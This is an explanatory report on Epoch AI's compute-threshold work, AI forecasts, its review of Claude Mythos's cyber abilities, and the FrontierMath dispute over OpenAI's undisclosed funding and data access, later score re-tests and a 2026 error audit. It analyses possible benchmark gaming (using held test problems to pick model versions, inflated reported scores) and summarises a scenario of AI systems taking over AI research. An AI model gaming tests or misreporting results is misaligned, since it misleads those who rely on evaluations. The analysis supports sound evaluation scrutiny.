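Erben and colleagues therefore recommended using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than every model with a particular capability. They proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. With Epoch AI's current estimate of 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, the second rule would set the threshold at 5 × 10^25, half of the 10^26 that the same study recommended. The law would also then depend on an outside estimate, and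 a threefold error in the Grok 4 figure would change the threshold for every developer by the same factor.

The advice to raise the threshold was based on the assumption that training compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving. The "Rosetta Stone" study later estimated algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, slightly faster than the growth in compute. And if Kaplan is right about Anthropic's training runs, a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. That is a serious problem for SB 53's definition of a frontier model, and it strengthens the case for keeping the EU's threshold at 10^25, though the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

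### Epoch AI's own forecasts

Epoch AI also makes its own forecasts. *AI in 2030* describes a path it considers feasible, in which the largest models of 2030 would take 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025 and investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. This path continues the existing trend, since compute that grows fivefold a year increases a thousandfold in about 4.3 years.

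The report's main contribution is a list of what could break the trend: a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how companies develop AI, such as automating much of the research. Epoch AI had run into the energy limit when it built its threshold forecast. Its first median scenario had a $300 billion cluster in 2030, but the total power needed to train all the models looked unreasonably high, so the researchers cut the cluster to $200 billion. The revised scenario needs about 50 gigawatts for training, roughly half of the worldwide AI capacity they expected by 2030. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, which they call plausible but unlikely.

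The GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) covers the whole economy. In GATE, investment in AI hardware and research automates more work, which raises output, and people can then invest part of the extra output in more AI. If this loop is strong enough, growth becomes explosive, with more than a fifth of yearly output going back into AI. Epoch AI says that GATE has over forty parameters and still needs calibrating with real-world data before it can produce realistic predictions. It is therefore most useful for finding out which assumptions lead to explosive growth.

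Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) acknowledges that forecasts like these extend the trends that are easy to measure, while many forecasters really want to know how close AI is to doing AI research.

### Past projections and what happened

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known forecast that draws on Epoch AI's data. It tells a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman. Epoch AI's list of works that cite it includes the scenario's supplement on how fast AI could take off. The scenario's compute figures for GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP) and GPT-4 (2 × 10^25 FLOP) also agree with Epoch AI's estimates.

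AI 2027 forecast faster growth in training compute than Epoch AI's trend. In its scenario for late 2025, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 is trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 200 times as much as GPT-4. That implies growth of about seven times a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, compared with Epoch AI's range of four to six. The largest known training run at the end of 2025 was Grok 4's, about an eighth the size of Agent-1's. A note later added to AI 2027 says that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later, so the lag in compute doesn't refute the whole forecast.

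Epoch AI's own projection has the same problem. Growth of 4.6 times a year from Grok-3 would put the largest training run at almost 7 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known. Some undisclosed runs are probably bigger, since outside guesses for Claude Mythos are around 10^27 FLOP, but that is still well below the projection.

The median scenario assumed that investment in the largest training run would triple every year. Total spending on compute has kept up with that rate, growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. The companies probably used the extra computing power for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, so the largest run grew more slowly than the budget. If so, Epoch AI was right about how fast spending would grow but wrong to assume that the final training run would grow with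 it.

### Why shared data don't settle forecasts

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, know the same data well but make different forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked them how likely an "intelligence explosion" is before 2029, meaning a burst of progress that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil said about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo said more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

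Erdil traced the disagreement to the idea of a software-only singularity, in which AI systems could keep improving AI research without more chips or much new data from the outside world. Better systems would use the same chips more efficiently to develop even better ones, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly.

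A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Halving the compute needed for a given performance ten times would reduce it about a thousandfold. At the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, the first halving would take 4.6 months. If AI takes over the research and each halving takes 20 percent less time than the one before, all ten take about 20 months. If progress gets harder with a fixed supply of chips and each halving takes 20 percent longer, they take about ten years.

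The historical data can't easily show which is right, because companies improved their algorithms while also buying far more chips. According to Epoch AI's threshold report, the two seem to have grown together. To separate them, researchers would need to see how fast algorithms improve when computing power stays the same.

Evidence about automation would also help. David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that AI could "not yet" automate AI research. That is compatible with either forecast, since Kokotajlo doesn't expect such automation before 2027. If companies automate their research and progress still doesn't speed up much, Erdil's view will look more plausible.

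### The review of Claude Mythos

In June 2026, Epoch AI independently assessed competing claims about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had said the model was a leap in both finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A month after the release, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many in cybersecurity had reacted more calmly than governments, and that some thought the wider response was overblown. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests.

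Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately. For exploiting known flaws, the researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks into a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. According to the review, the models had looked equal because some people had tested an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and because several of the first benchmarks were too easy to separate the models.

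The evidence on finding flaws was more ambiguous. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and in judging which flaws were serious.

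*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives some support to the finding on exploits. It describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. This support is only partly independent, because Epoch AI included the institute's results in its index. For this review, Epoch AI compiled public results and did not test the model itself. Several of those results came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in a company's own testing could have affected the verdict. The appendix lists the source of each set of scores, so readers can leave out any they don't trust.

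### What happens when everyone uses the same source

Erdil and Kokotajlo had a shared set of estimates, so they could debate what happens when AI takes over research. Otherwise they might have spent the debate arguing about how fast compute had grown, which is a less important question. A correction to a shared source can also reach everyone who uses it, provided they update their own work.

An error in Epoch AI's figures also reaches everyone who uses them. If its training compute estimates for recent closed models were several times too high, a regulator would expect too many models above a threshold, and a forecaster would underestimate how quickly algorithms had improved. If a think tank, a government adviser and a forecasting group all report the same trend, they can seem to confirm it independently even when all three took it from the same database.

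The people who might catch such an error also work closely together. Sevilla and Heim co-wrote the EU study, and Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI commented on it. The study's lead author, Alexander Erben, commented on Epoch AI's threshold forecast, as did Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Such overlap is ordinary in a small field, but the reviewers may share Epoch AI's assumptions.

The EU can get independent figures because the AI Act requires developers to document their compute use and notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended that developers calculate the total both by counting operations and by counting chips, so that officials can look for inconsistencies. Officials could then compare these reports with Epoch AI's estimates to measure its errors. Other users of the database would benefit only if the Commission published the results, at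 least as averages that don't reveal any one company's figures.

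## How OpenAI came to fund FrontierMath without being named

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's best-known benchmark. OpenAI paid for the problems, owned them and had most of the solutions, although developers aren't supposed to know the answers to a benchmark. Epoch AI named OpenAI as a supporter six weeks after launching FrontierMath, and took another month to explain what the company had access to.

### What FrontierMath tests

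*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark on November 8, 2024, describing it as a set of hundreds of original problems developed with more than 60 mathematicians. The contributors included professors, Fields medalists and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. The problems range from computational number theory to abstract algebraic geometry, and a specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one.

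According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. It doesn't have to write a proof. Software checks the answer and awards one point or none, so Epoch AI can test a model on the whole set without paying mathematicians to read its work, but the software can't check how the model reached its answer. The designers wanted answers large or complicated enough that someone who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1 percent chance of guessing correctly.

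That doesn't help if a model has already seen the answer. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, so a published problem and its solution can easily end up in the training data. A model that has memorized the answer then scores the same as one that worked it out. So every problem had to be new and unpublished, and Epoch AI released only five of them, with solutions, at launch.

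The problems are grouped by difficulty into four tiers. The first three cover undergraduate, graduate and research-level challenges, according to Scientific American. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, is meant to be hard even for academic mathematicians. Tiers 1–3 originally had 300 problems and Tier 4 had 50, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a post by the LessWrong user 7vik, reports that about a quarter of the early problems were at olympiad level, half were of middling difficulty, and a quarter would take an expert in the field a few weeks. The mathematicians received roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. At those rates, 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000 in fees, excluding staff and reviewers.

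### From the commission to the apology

Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of GitHub, paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the institute then approached several possible funders and partnered with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch but got permission only ahead of OpenAI's December announcement of its o3 model.

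Epoch AI therefore published its paper on November 7 without naming the funder, and didn't add the name in the next three versions. It had tested six models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, and none solved more than 2 percent of the problems.

On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the FrontierMath problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch AI posted a fifth version of the paper the same day, with a sentence thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI also announced the partnership but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had solutions to them.

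In January 2025, a contractor who writes as Meemi complained on LessWrong that Epoch AI had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding. Meemi had also heard secondhand that OpenAI had the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied with an apology, which Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes at length. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to much of the dataset and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material, and that a holdout set OpenAI hadn't seen allowed Epoch AI to verify results independently.

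Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch AI was still developing the holdout set and couldn't vouch for o3's score until it had run its own test. The Effective Altruism Forum user bruce, who kept a dated summary of the dispute, added this correction on January 19. By January 24, Besiroglu had posted a longer apology on social media and Epoch AI had published its clarification.

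### What the contract allowed

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI's clarification divides them as follows:

| | 250 problems | 50 holdout problems |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Access to the problem statements | Epoch AI and OpenAI | Epoch AI and OpenAI |
| Access to the solutions | Epoch AI and OpenAI | Epoch AI only |

Epoch AI can test any company's model on all the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the questions or answers to anyone else. Google and Anthropic can therefore learn how their models scored, but only OpenAI can run the test in-house whenever it likes.

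The nondisclosure clause covered public statements about OpenAI's involvement but did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The agreement about training was only verbal, and Epoch AI didn't mention it in the clarification, so the main public evidence for it is Besiroglu's comment.

### Whether contributors could give informed consent

Some mathematicians don't want to help AI companies build more capable models, and others might want to know whom they are helping before they agree. According to The Decoder's summary of Meemi's post, most of FrontierMath's contributors believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use it. They had signed their own nondisclosure agreements covering the problems.

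Epoch AI has accepted most of this complaint. In the clarification, it acknowledged that many contributors didn't know about the sponsorship. Sevilla wrote for Epoch AI in June 2025 that it had made the mistake of disclosing the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. A contributor who doesn't suspect a corporate sponsor has no reason to ask. The contract is a poor excuse, because it allowed Epoch AI to give everyone at least a general warning.

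Not every contributor objected. One mathematician, commenting on 7vik's post, wrote that it had been clear from the beginning to anyone "reading between the lines" that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. The mathematician thought the project did less for safety, relative to how much it advanced AI, than their other research, and drafted a withdrawal email but never sent it. In hindsight, they considered staying the right decision and a good learning experience. When someone replying to Meemi's post urged Epoch AI to get in writing OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems, another contributor answered that this wouldn't be very reassuring, since it was hard to see how anyone could check it.

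Nobody has established how many contributors knew that OpenAI was the sponsor or how many would have refused to work for it. 7vik thought a number of them might have refused. Even those who would have accepted lacked information that could have affected their price, since a mathematician may write a problem for a nonprofit for $300 but expect more from OpenAI. The complaint is therefore justified even if few would have dropped out.

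### Whether Epoch AI misled the public

When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, it described the problems as unpublished. This was literally true, but readers would naturally have concluded that no AI company had them, and Epoch AI knew that one did.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told the journal Science that if AI could get anywhere on FrontierMath, it was "game over for mathematicians". A few weeks later, OpenAI announced its score of 25 percent. In *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), a discussion among users of the proof-checking language Lean, Buzzard wrote that he had been "tricked" into the remark and called the whole affair a publicity stunt.

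Buzzard's complaint is partly about difficulty. Jason Rute, an AI researcher in the same discussion, thought Epoch AI had made the whole benchmark sound like research-level mathematics or harder, when about a quarter of it was at olympiad or undergraduate level. A score of 25 percent therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can do research mathematics. OpenAI hadn't said how o3's correct answers were distributed across the tiers. A commenter on 7vik's post pointed to remarks by Glazer suggesting that some were from harder tiers.

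Rute nevertheless thought critics were being "way too hard" on Epoch AI, which he believed had made a huge mistake but was sincerely trying to correct it. Joseph Myers, another participant, said mathematicians were predisposed to be suspicious because researchers in their field normally acknowledge their grants, which anyone can look up, while AI companies often announce results without releasing enough detail for others to reproduce them.

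Epoch AI says in its defense that it asked OpenAI for permission to name it before the launch. That explains why it didn't name the company until December 20, although Epoch AI had agreed to the clause and could have delayed the launch. But it doesn't explain why Epoch AI, once free to name OpenAI, left out the company's ownership and data access for another month. Besiroglu said the contract had covered the data access too, but in its clarification Epoch AI acknowledges the later omission without blaming the contract.

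There is no proof that anyone set out to deceive. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, accused OpenAI of deliberately structuring its presentation of o3 to look closer to human-level general intelligence than it was. The known facts show poor disclosure by both OpenAI and Epoch AI, but OpenAI's reason for wanting to stay unnamed is not known. bruce asked what Epoch AI had done to improve transparency between receiving the nondisclosure terms and signing them, and Epoch AI didn't address this in its clarification.

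### Whether OpenAI gained an unfair advantage

OpenAI had solutions to FrontierMath problems that none of its competitors had, but there is no good evidence that it trained o3 on them, which would have been the crudest way to use them. Glazer believed o3's score was legitimate, and 7vik doubted that OpenAI would waste such a valuable test by having a model memorize it.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied it in a statement that bruce's summary quotes. McAleese said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". It had downloaded the benchmark long after freezing its training data, he said, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce. The dates make this plausible. Epoch AI hired Glazer for the project in September 2024, so most of the problems were probably no more than about three months old when OpenAI announced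 o3.

But a company can benefit from a test without training on it. While developing a model, researchers try many variations and keep the ones that work best, and a hard, reliable test helps them choose. Suppose OpenAI had ten versions of a model, each of which would solve 25 percent of such problems on average. On 250 problems, the standard deviation of the score would be

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.027,

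or 2.7 percentage points. If the versions' successes were independent, the best of the ten would typically score about 29 percent by luck alone. OpenAI could announce that version's score, while a competitor that had never seen the test would get no such boost. Repeated testing can also help researchers make real improvements, which is what worried one commenter on 7vik's post and several people who replied to Meemi's.

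7vik described a subtler use, saying that hard problems with solutions would be good for checking the scores from a process reward model. Some developers train these models to score each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. 7vik presented this use as a possibility and didn't accuse OpenAI of it.

One commenter replied that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians and built a similar set itself with only a short delay. Even $300,000 in fees is a small sum for OpenAI, so its advantage in building better models was probably modest. Its advantage on the leaderboard is harder to dismiss, because a competitor could hire mathematicians to build a similar test but still couldn't practice on FrontierMath itself.

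The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the holdout set, which was meant to settle such doubts, couldn't do so, because if OpenAI has the problem statements, it can pay mathematicians to solve them. OpenAI could afford to do this for 50 problems, but Romer had no evidence that it planned to, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet. He also wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent test of o3. Epoch AI tested the model after its public release.

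Romer was right that the terms fell short of what Glazer had promised. Glazer had written that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the holdout problems and that the test would be "airtight". Under the contract, these claims could be true only if Epoch AI tested the model before handing over the problem statements.

McAleese's denial covers o1 and o3 but not later models. Sevilla acknowledged in June 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results, and the company still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but a narrow FrontierMath lead for an OpenAI model over a competitor's deserves less weight than the same lead on a test neither company has seen.

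### What Epoch AI promised and what it did next

In the January 2025 clarification, Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In June, Sevilla added that Epoch AI would keep ownership of its future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access, and never release a benchmark without naming its funders.

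OpenAI had already commissioned Tier 4, the next large project, by the time of the clarification. Epoch AI named OpenAI as the funder on the benchmark's page, as promised, but OpenAI was again the only AI company with access. This didn't break the pledges about ownership and equal access, because they applied only to later benchmarks and so didn't cover the one that had caused the dispute. Outsiders also can't easily check whether every mathematician who worked on Tier 4 knew about the sponsor beforehand.

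FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, is a better test of the reforms. It consists of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, so no sponsor can get the answers in advance. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. A verifier can be fairly simple even when the problem is very hard, just as it is easy to check that a number satisfies an equation but may be difficult to find it.

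Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that the institute alone owns this benchmark and that anyone can buy access to the verifiers. It lists Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, as the funder of the pilot. Epoch AI has therefore kept its promises about ownership and disclosure, and its offer to sell access to anyone matches the equitable access that Sevilla described.

At launch, though, OpenAI was the only buyer of the verifiers. It could check as many attempted solutions as it liked, while companies without them had to rely on Epoch AI, which usually runs each model four times on a problem. Selling the verifiers is fairer than the original arrangement because competitors can buy the same access, but how much fairer depends partly on the price, which Epoch AI doesn't give.

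OpenAI also paid for the 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, and Epoch AI released a large set of corrections to the benchmark that June. It is reasonable for OpenAI to pay for repairs to a test it owns, but it would help readers to know whether OpenAI had any say in which problems changed. Google DeepMind paid in 2026 to have its own system, which Epoch AI lists as "AI co-mathematician", evaluated on FrontierMath. OpenAI's competitors can therefore pay to have a system tested on the benchmark, but they need OpenAI's permission to see the private problems.

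### What to ask about a sponsored benchmark

7vik's post asks the makers of future benchmarks to say who funds them and who can see the data, and to put the rules for using the data in writing. Contributors considering an invitation, and readers looking at a record score, can ask more specific questions:

- Who is paying, and can the organizers say so now? If a contract prevents them from naming the sponsor, can they at least say that it is an AI company?
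- Who owns the problems, and can the owner keep them from competitors?
- Who gets the problem statements, who gets the solutions, and when?
- Does a written agreement limit how the sponsor can use the material? It should cover choosing between versions of a model as well as training.
- Does the holdout set already exist, and has the sponsor seen its questions?
- Who ran the test behind the published score, and how many of the correct answers were to the easiest problems?
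- Can other companies get the same access, and at what price?

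## Checking FrontierMath's scores and its problems

People doubted OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath because the company had seen most of the benchmark. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's models itself and compared their results on problems the company had and problems it didn't. Neither check produced good evidence of cheating. Errors in 42 percent of the problems were a more serious fault, though nobody was arguing about them in 2025.

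### Testing the released o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI tested it within days. The model solved about 10 percent of the problems, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, whereas OpenAI had announced 25 percent in December.

OpenAI had published two scores for o3 in December. A commenter from Epoch AI on the LessWrong post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* described them as at most 10 percent and at least 25 percent. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it answer many times and submitting the most common answer. Epoch AI's result agrees with the lower score.

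The model had also changed. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more generally useful. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, also said the released o3 was a different model.

Epoch AI suggested three other possible causes: more test-time compute, a better scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and manage its work), and a different set of problems. OpenAI had used a November 2024 version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290 from a later version.

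The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10 percent on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the older 180, the released o3 would have scored only

29 ÷ 180 ≈ 16 percent

on OpenAI's set. Epoch AI had also made ten problems public and left them out of its test. If all ten came from the older set and o3 could solve every one, its score would still be only 39 ÷ 180, or 22 percent.

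OpenAI's smaller o3-mini model had a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32 percent when the model could use Python, and Epoch AI measured 11 percent. The commenter from Epoch AI didn't know exactly how OpenAI got its higher scores, but was "pretty sure" that the public couldn't reproduce them. The similar gap in both models suggests that it came mostly from how OpenAI ran its tests.

The low score on the re-test is mild evidence against memorization. A model that had memorized the answers wouldn't need much computation to repeat them, and the released version would probably have kept some of them. The re-test can't rule out that OpenAI used the problems to choose between versions of o3.

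Epoch AI's own settings affect scores too. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because they were increasingly running out. Connection failures also lowered some models' scores. In the July 2025 test of xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked those as wrong. Grok 4's score of 2 percent therefore can't be fairly compared with that of a model that had no such failures.

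### Comparing the problems OpenAI had with those it didn't

If OpenAI's access inflated its scores, its models should do better on the problems it had than on those Epoch AI withheld. The clearest comparison is on Tier 4, where OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give results for three OpenAI models:

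| Model | Solved of the 28 OpenAI had | Solved of the 20 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model was tuned to the problems OpenAI had. That conclusion is correct, but 48 problems are too few to support a much stronger one.

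GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems in total. If those had fallen at random among the 48, the withheld set would have contained

18 × 20 ÷ 48 = 7.5

of them on average, and it actually contained 11. Counting all the possible ways to distribute 18 solved problems shows that a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by luck about 7 percent of the time. Epoch AI likewise reported that the difference was not statistically significant.

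Such small sets could also hide a real advantage. The standard error of the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's two scores, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 28 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. Suppose access had helped the model solve three extra problems. Its score on OpenAI's 28 would have risen by 11 points, which is less than one standard error.

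Testing three models is less informative than it seems, because all three were tested on the same 20 withheld problems. If those problems happen to be easier, every model will do better on them. Results for a competitor's model would be a useful control. If Claude or Gemini had the same gap between the two sets, the likely reason would be a difference in the problems' difficulty.

On Tiers 1–3, which have more problems, the difference goes the other way. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 unpublished problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of those but 42 percent of the other 53. With a margin of error of about 15 points, the effect of access could range from slightly negative to a gain of 25 points. Besiroglu and colleagues had said that Epoch AI would choose the withheld solutions at random, so the two sets are less likely to differ in difficulty here. But OpenAI had the statements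 of all 290 problems and could have worked out the missing answers.

Together, the comparisons make large-scale memorization unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest boost to scores. They are also based on a version of the benchmark that turned out to have many mistakes.

### How many problems were wrong

Epoch AI's first estimate of FrontierMath's error rate was far too low. At launch, it said that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. A second review of a random sample found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correcting, a rate Epoch AI considered comparable to those of other major machine learning benchmarks.

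That estimate came from only 35 problems that the second reviewers looked at. Elliot Glazer and colleagues reported wrong answers in two of them in the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark. This result is compatible with a true error rate from about 1 to 19 percent.

More errors turned up as models improved. While testing GPT-5.2 in January 2026, Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems. The grading program for one had rejected correct answers from five OpenAI models, and the other had an error in its problem statement. Epoch AI also corrected one of its public sample problems after finding that several models had correctly answered the question as printed.

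On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. The corrected benchmark, version 2, came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these numbers:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
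| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 128 (43%) | 19 (38%) | 147 (42%) |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The difference between 1 in 20 and 42 percent is too large to come from an unlucky sample. If a third of the problems had fatal errors and the second reviewers could recognize them all, the chance of their finding two or fewer in 35 problems would be about 1 in 9,000. Either the problems Epoch AI added later were much worse, or the reviewers missed most of the errors.

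The second explanation is more likely. Fully checking a FrontierMath problem means solving it, which takes a specialist hours or days. A reviewer who only reads the author's solution can easily accept the same plausible but false step the author did. The answer is also a single number or expression, so one small slip anywhere in a long derivation makes it wrong. A proof in an ordinary mathematical paper, by contrast, can contain a minor slip and still establish its theorem.

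AI models can attempt every problem several times. If different models keep reaching the same answer and it differs from the official one, the official answer is worth checking. Models can also check the author's solution for a bad step. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one.

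This division of work makes sense because models can check many problems cheaply, while mathematicians can judge whether an objection is right. But it probably finds more errors in problems that the models can solve than in those they can't. The screening models would also have missed an error if they made the same mistake as the problem's author. The 42 percent is therefore best read as the share of problems in which this audit found errors, and the share that ever had one may be higher.

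Epoch AI lists OpenAI as its partner for the audit. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result because its models were losing points for correct answers, but so were its competitors' models. Using one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic to find the errors was a sensible precaution, but the human check matters more.

The wrong answers could also help settle whether OpenAI's models memorized the solutions. A model that had memorized OpenAI's copy would repeat the incorrect official answers, which a model that reasons well should not do. If an OpenAI model had returned many of the old incorrect answers and other companies' models had not, that would be much stronger evidence of leakage than the holdout comparison. Epoch AI could check this because it has the old answers and its records of past runs.

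### Scores before and after the audit

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 38 percent on Tier 4 before the audit. A few months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 and 88 percent on the same tiers in version 2, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Models improved in that time, but some of the rise came from repairing the test.

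If about a third of the original problems were impossible to score correctly, even a perfect model would have got only about 67 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50 percent on Tiers 1–3 would then be three-quarters of the attainable score:

50 ÷ 67 ≈ 75 percent.

This figure is rough because some of the flags were mistaken and the errors may not be spread evenly across the tiers. But it shows why a trend line shouldn't combine scores from both versions.

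The audit should have changed the models' order less than their scores. A faulty problem lowers a model's score only if the model would otherwise have solved it. The strongest models therefore lose the most points and the gaps between models shrink, but a weaker model seldom overtakes a stronger one unless the two were nearly tied. GPT-5 Pro took the Tier 4 record from Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025 by a single problem, which was not a significant lead even before anyone knew about the errors.

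The best published results on Tier 4 are now close to perfect:

| Model | Tier 4, version 2 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% |

The figure for Fable 5 comes from Sina. It is one problem higher than the 88 percent The Decoder reported, so it is probably from a different run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds that model's score from 97.6 to 98 percent. Two of the 43 problems are public, so 97.6 percent corresponds to 40 of the remaining 41.

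These scores are better evidence about OpenAI's access than the holdout comparison. Anthropic had no access to the private problems, yet Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points and also beat the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Any advantage OpenAI got from its access was too small to keep its models ahead. GPT-6 Astra then missed only one problem, so it must have solved at least all but one of those Epoch AI had withheld, which memorization can't explain.

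In September 2026, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Earlier models had solved two of his other problems with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

Several conclusions that people drew from FrontierMath need revising:

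- The original finding that no model could solve more than 2 percent of the problems still holds. Allowing for a third of the problems being faulty would raise that to only 3 percent.
- Scores from 2025 and early 2026 understate what the models could do, especially the best ones.
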